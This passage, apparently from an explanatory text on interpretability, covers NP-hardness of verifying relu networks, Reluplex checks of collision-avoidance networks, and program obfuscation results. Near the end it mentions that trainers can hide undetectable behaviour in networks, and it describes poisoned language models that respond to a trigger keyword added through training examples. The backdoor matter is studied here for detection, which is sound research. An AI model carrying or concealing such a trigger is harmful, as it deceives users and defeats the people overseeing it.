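Each of the first four lines gives 1 if the list breaks one of the host's rules and 0 if it doesn't, so y is the number of broken rules. Inviting only b makes y zero. A person can check all eight possible lists.

A similar network for 60 guests and several hundred rules would be just as easy to understand, since each unit would still check one rule. But there would be 2<sup>60</sup> possible lists, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. Good programs skip most of the lists, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of rules.

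Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT when each rule involves three yes-or-no choices. A fast method for all cases of 3-SAT would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that people have tried to solve for decades, and most experts think that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would have the same consequence. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used networks much like this one to prove that checking properties of relu networks is NP-hard in general. (Their proof adds units to exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1, because a guest cannot half come.)

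The proof is about what a network can output across all possible inputs. It doesn't show that people cannot understand how the network works, and in this example they can. The same problem could arise in an ordinary program with several hundred `if` statements. A reader may therefore understand the algorithm completely and still be unable to say whether it will ever give a particular output.

The same researchers also showed that many real cases can be checked. They tested networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 relu units. Such a network has up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns of which units are zero, far too many to try one by one, so their program examines separate cases only when it has to. It proved several safety properties of these networks, found inputs for which some networks violated a property, and ran out of time on other checks.

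### Programs scrambled on purpose

With some programs, a reader cannot recover the method. A simple, related example is a login program that stores a scrambled version of a password instead of the original. When somebody types a word, the program scrambles it the same way and compares the results. Anyone with the program's text can see how the check works. But if the password is long and random and the scrambling is good, nobody can work out from the text in a reasonable time which word the program accepts, even though a short description of what it accepts exists.

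An obfuscator similarly rewrites a whole program so that the outputs stay the same but the text reveals as little as possible about the original. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues considered a very strict standard, under which having the rewritten text would be no more useful than being able to try inputs and see the outputs. They proved that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program. Their proof uses specially constructed programs that output a secret when given their own text as input. Someone who can only try inputs does not have that text.

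They also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs that have the same length and give the same output for every input. Given an obfuscated version of one of them, a reader with a realistic amount of computing time cannot do noticeably better than guess which program it came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) showed how to build such an obfuscator if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

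The two-input task shows what this would conceal. One network for the task counts the inputs that are on, and another measures the difference between them. If both were written as programs for on-off inputs and padded to the same length, they would meet the conditions. A reader given an obfuscated version of one could learn the function by trying all four inputs, but could not tell whether the original program had counted the inputs or measured their difference. Theorists have also shown that, under similar assumptions, someone who trains a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

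An obfuscated program has a readable version, so the difficulty of reading it comes from the encoding rather than the task. But a reader cannot expect to overcome it by being cleverer. With unlimited time, a reader could search all short programs for one that gives the same outputs, but even that search could not show which of two equivalent programs was the original.

These results do not settle how hard ordinary trained networks are to read. If P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, NP-hardness rules out a fast method for every relu network, but a method that fails on some networks could still work on nearly every network that people train. Obfuscation requires somebody to scramble a program using random choices that the reader does not know, and gradient descent does not include such a step. Gradient descent makes small changes that each reduce the loss, so it is poorly suited to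 finding a calculation in which a nearly correct version works no better than a wrong one. For example, Finzi and colleagues' network never learned rule 30, a short cellular automaton rule.

Networks can still be hard to read when nobody has tried to make them so. The harmful connections that Turner and colleagues found in a tiny language model came from ordinary training. So did the poisoned models' response to the keyword, because the researchers added it through training examples, without cryptography. No theorem implies that the keyword had to stay hidden. Astra had to look for it without running any code, and Goworek and colleagues hope programming tools would help.
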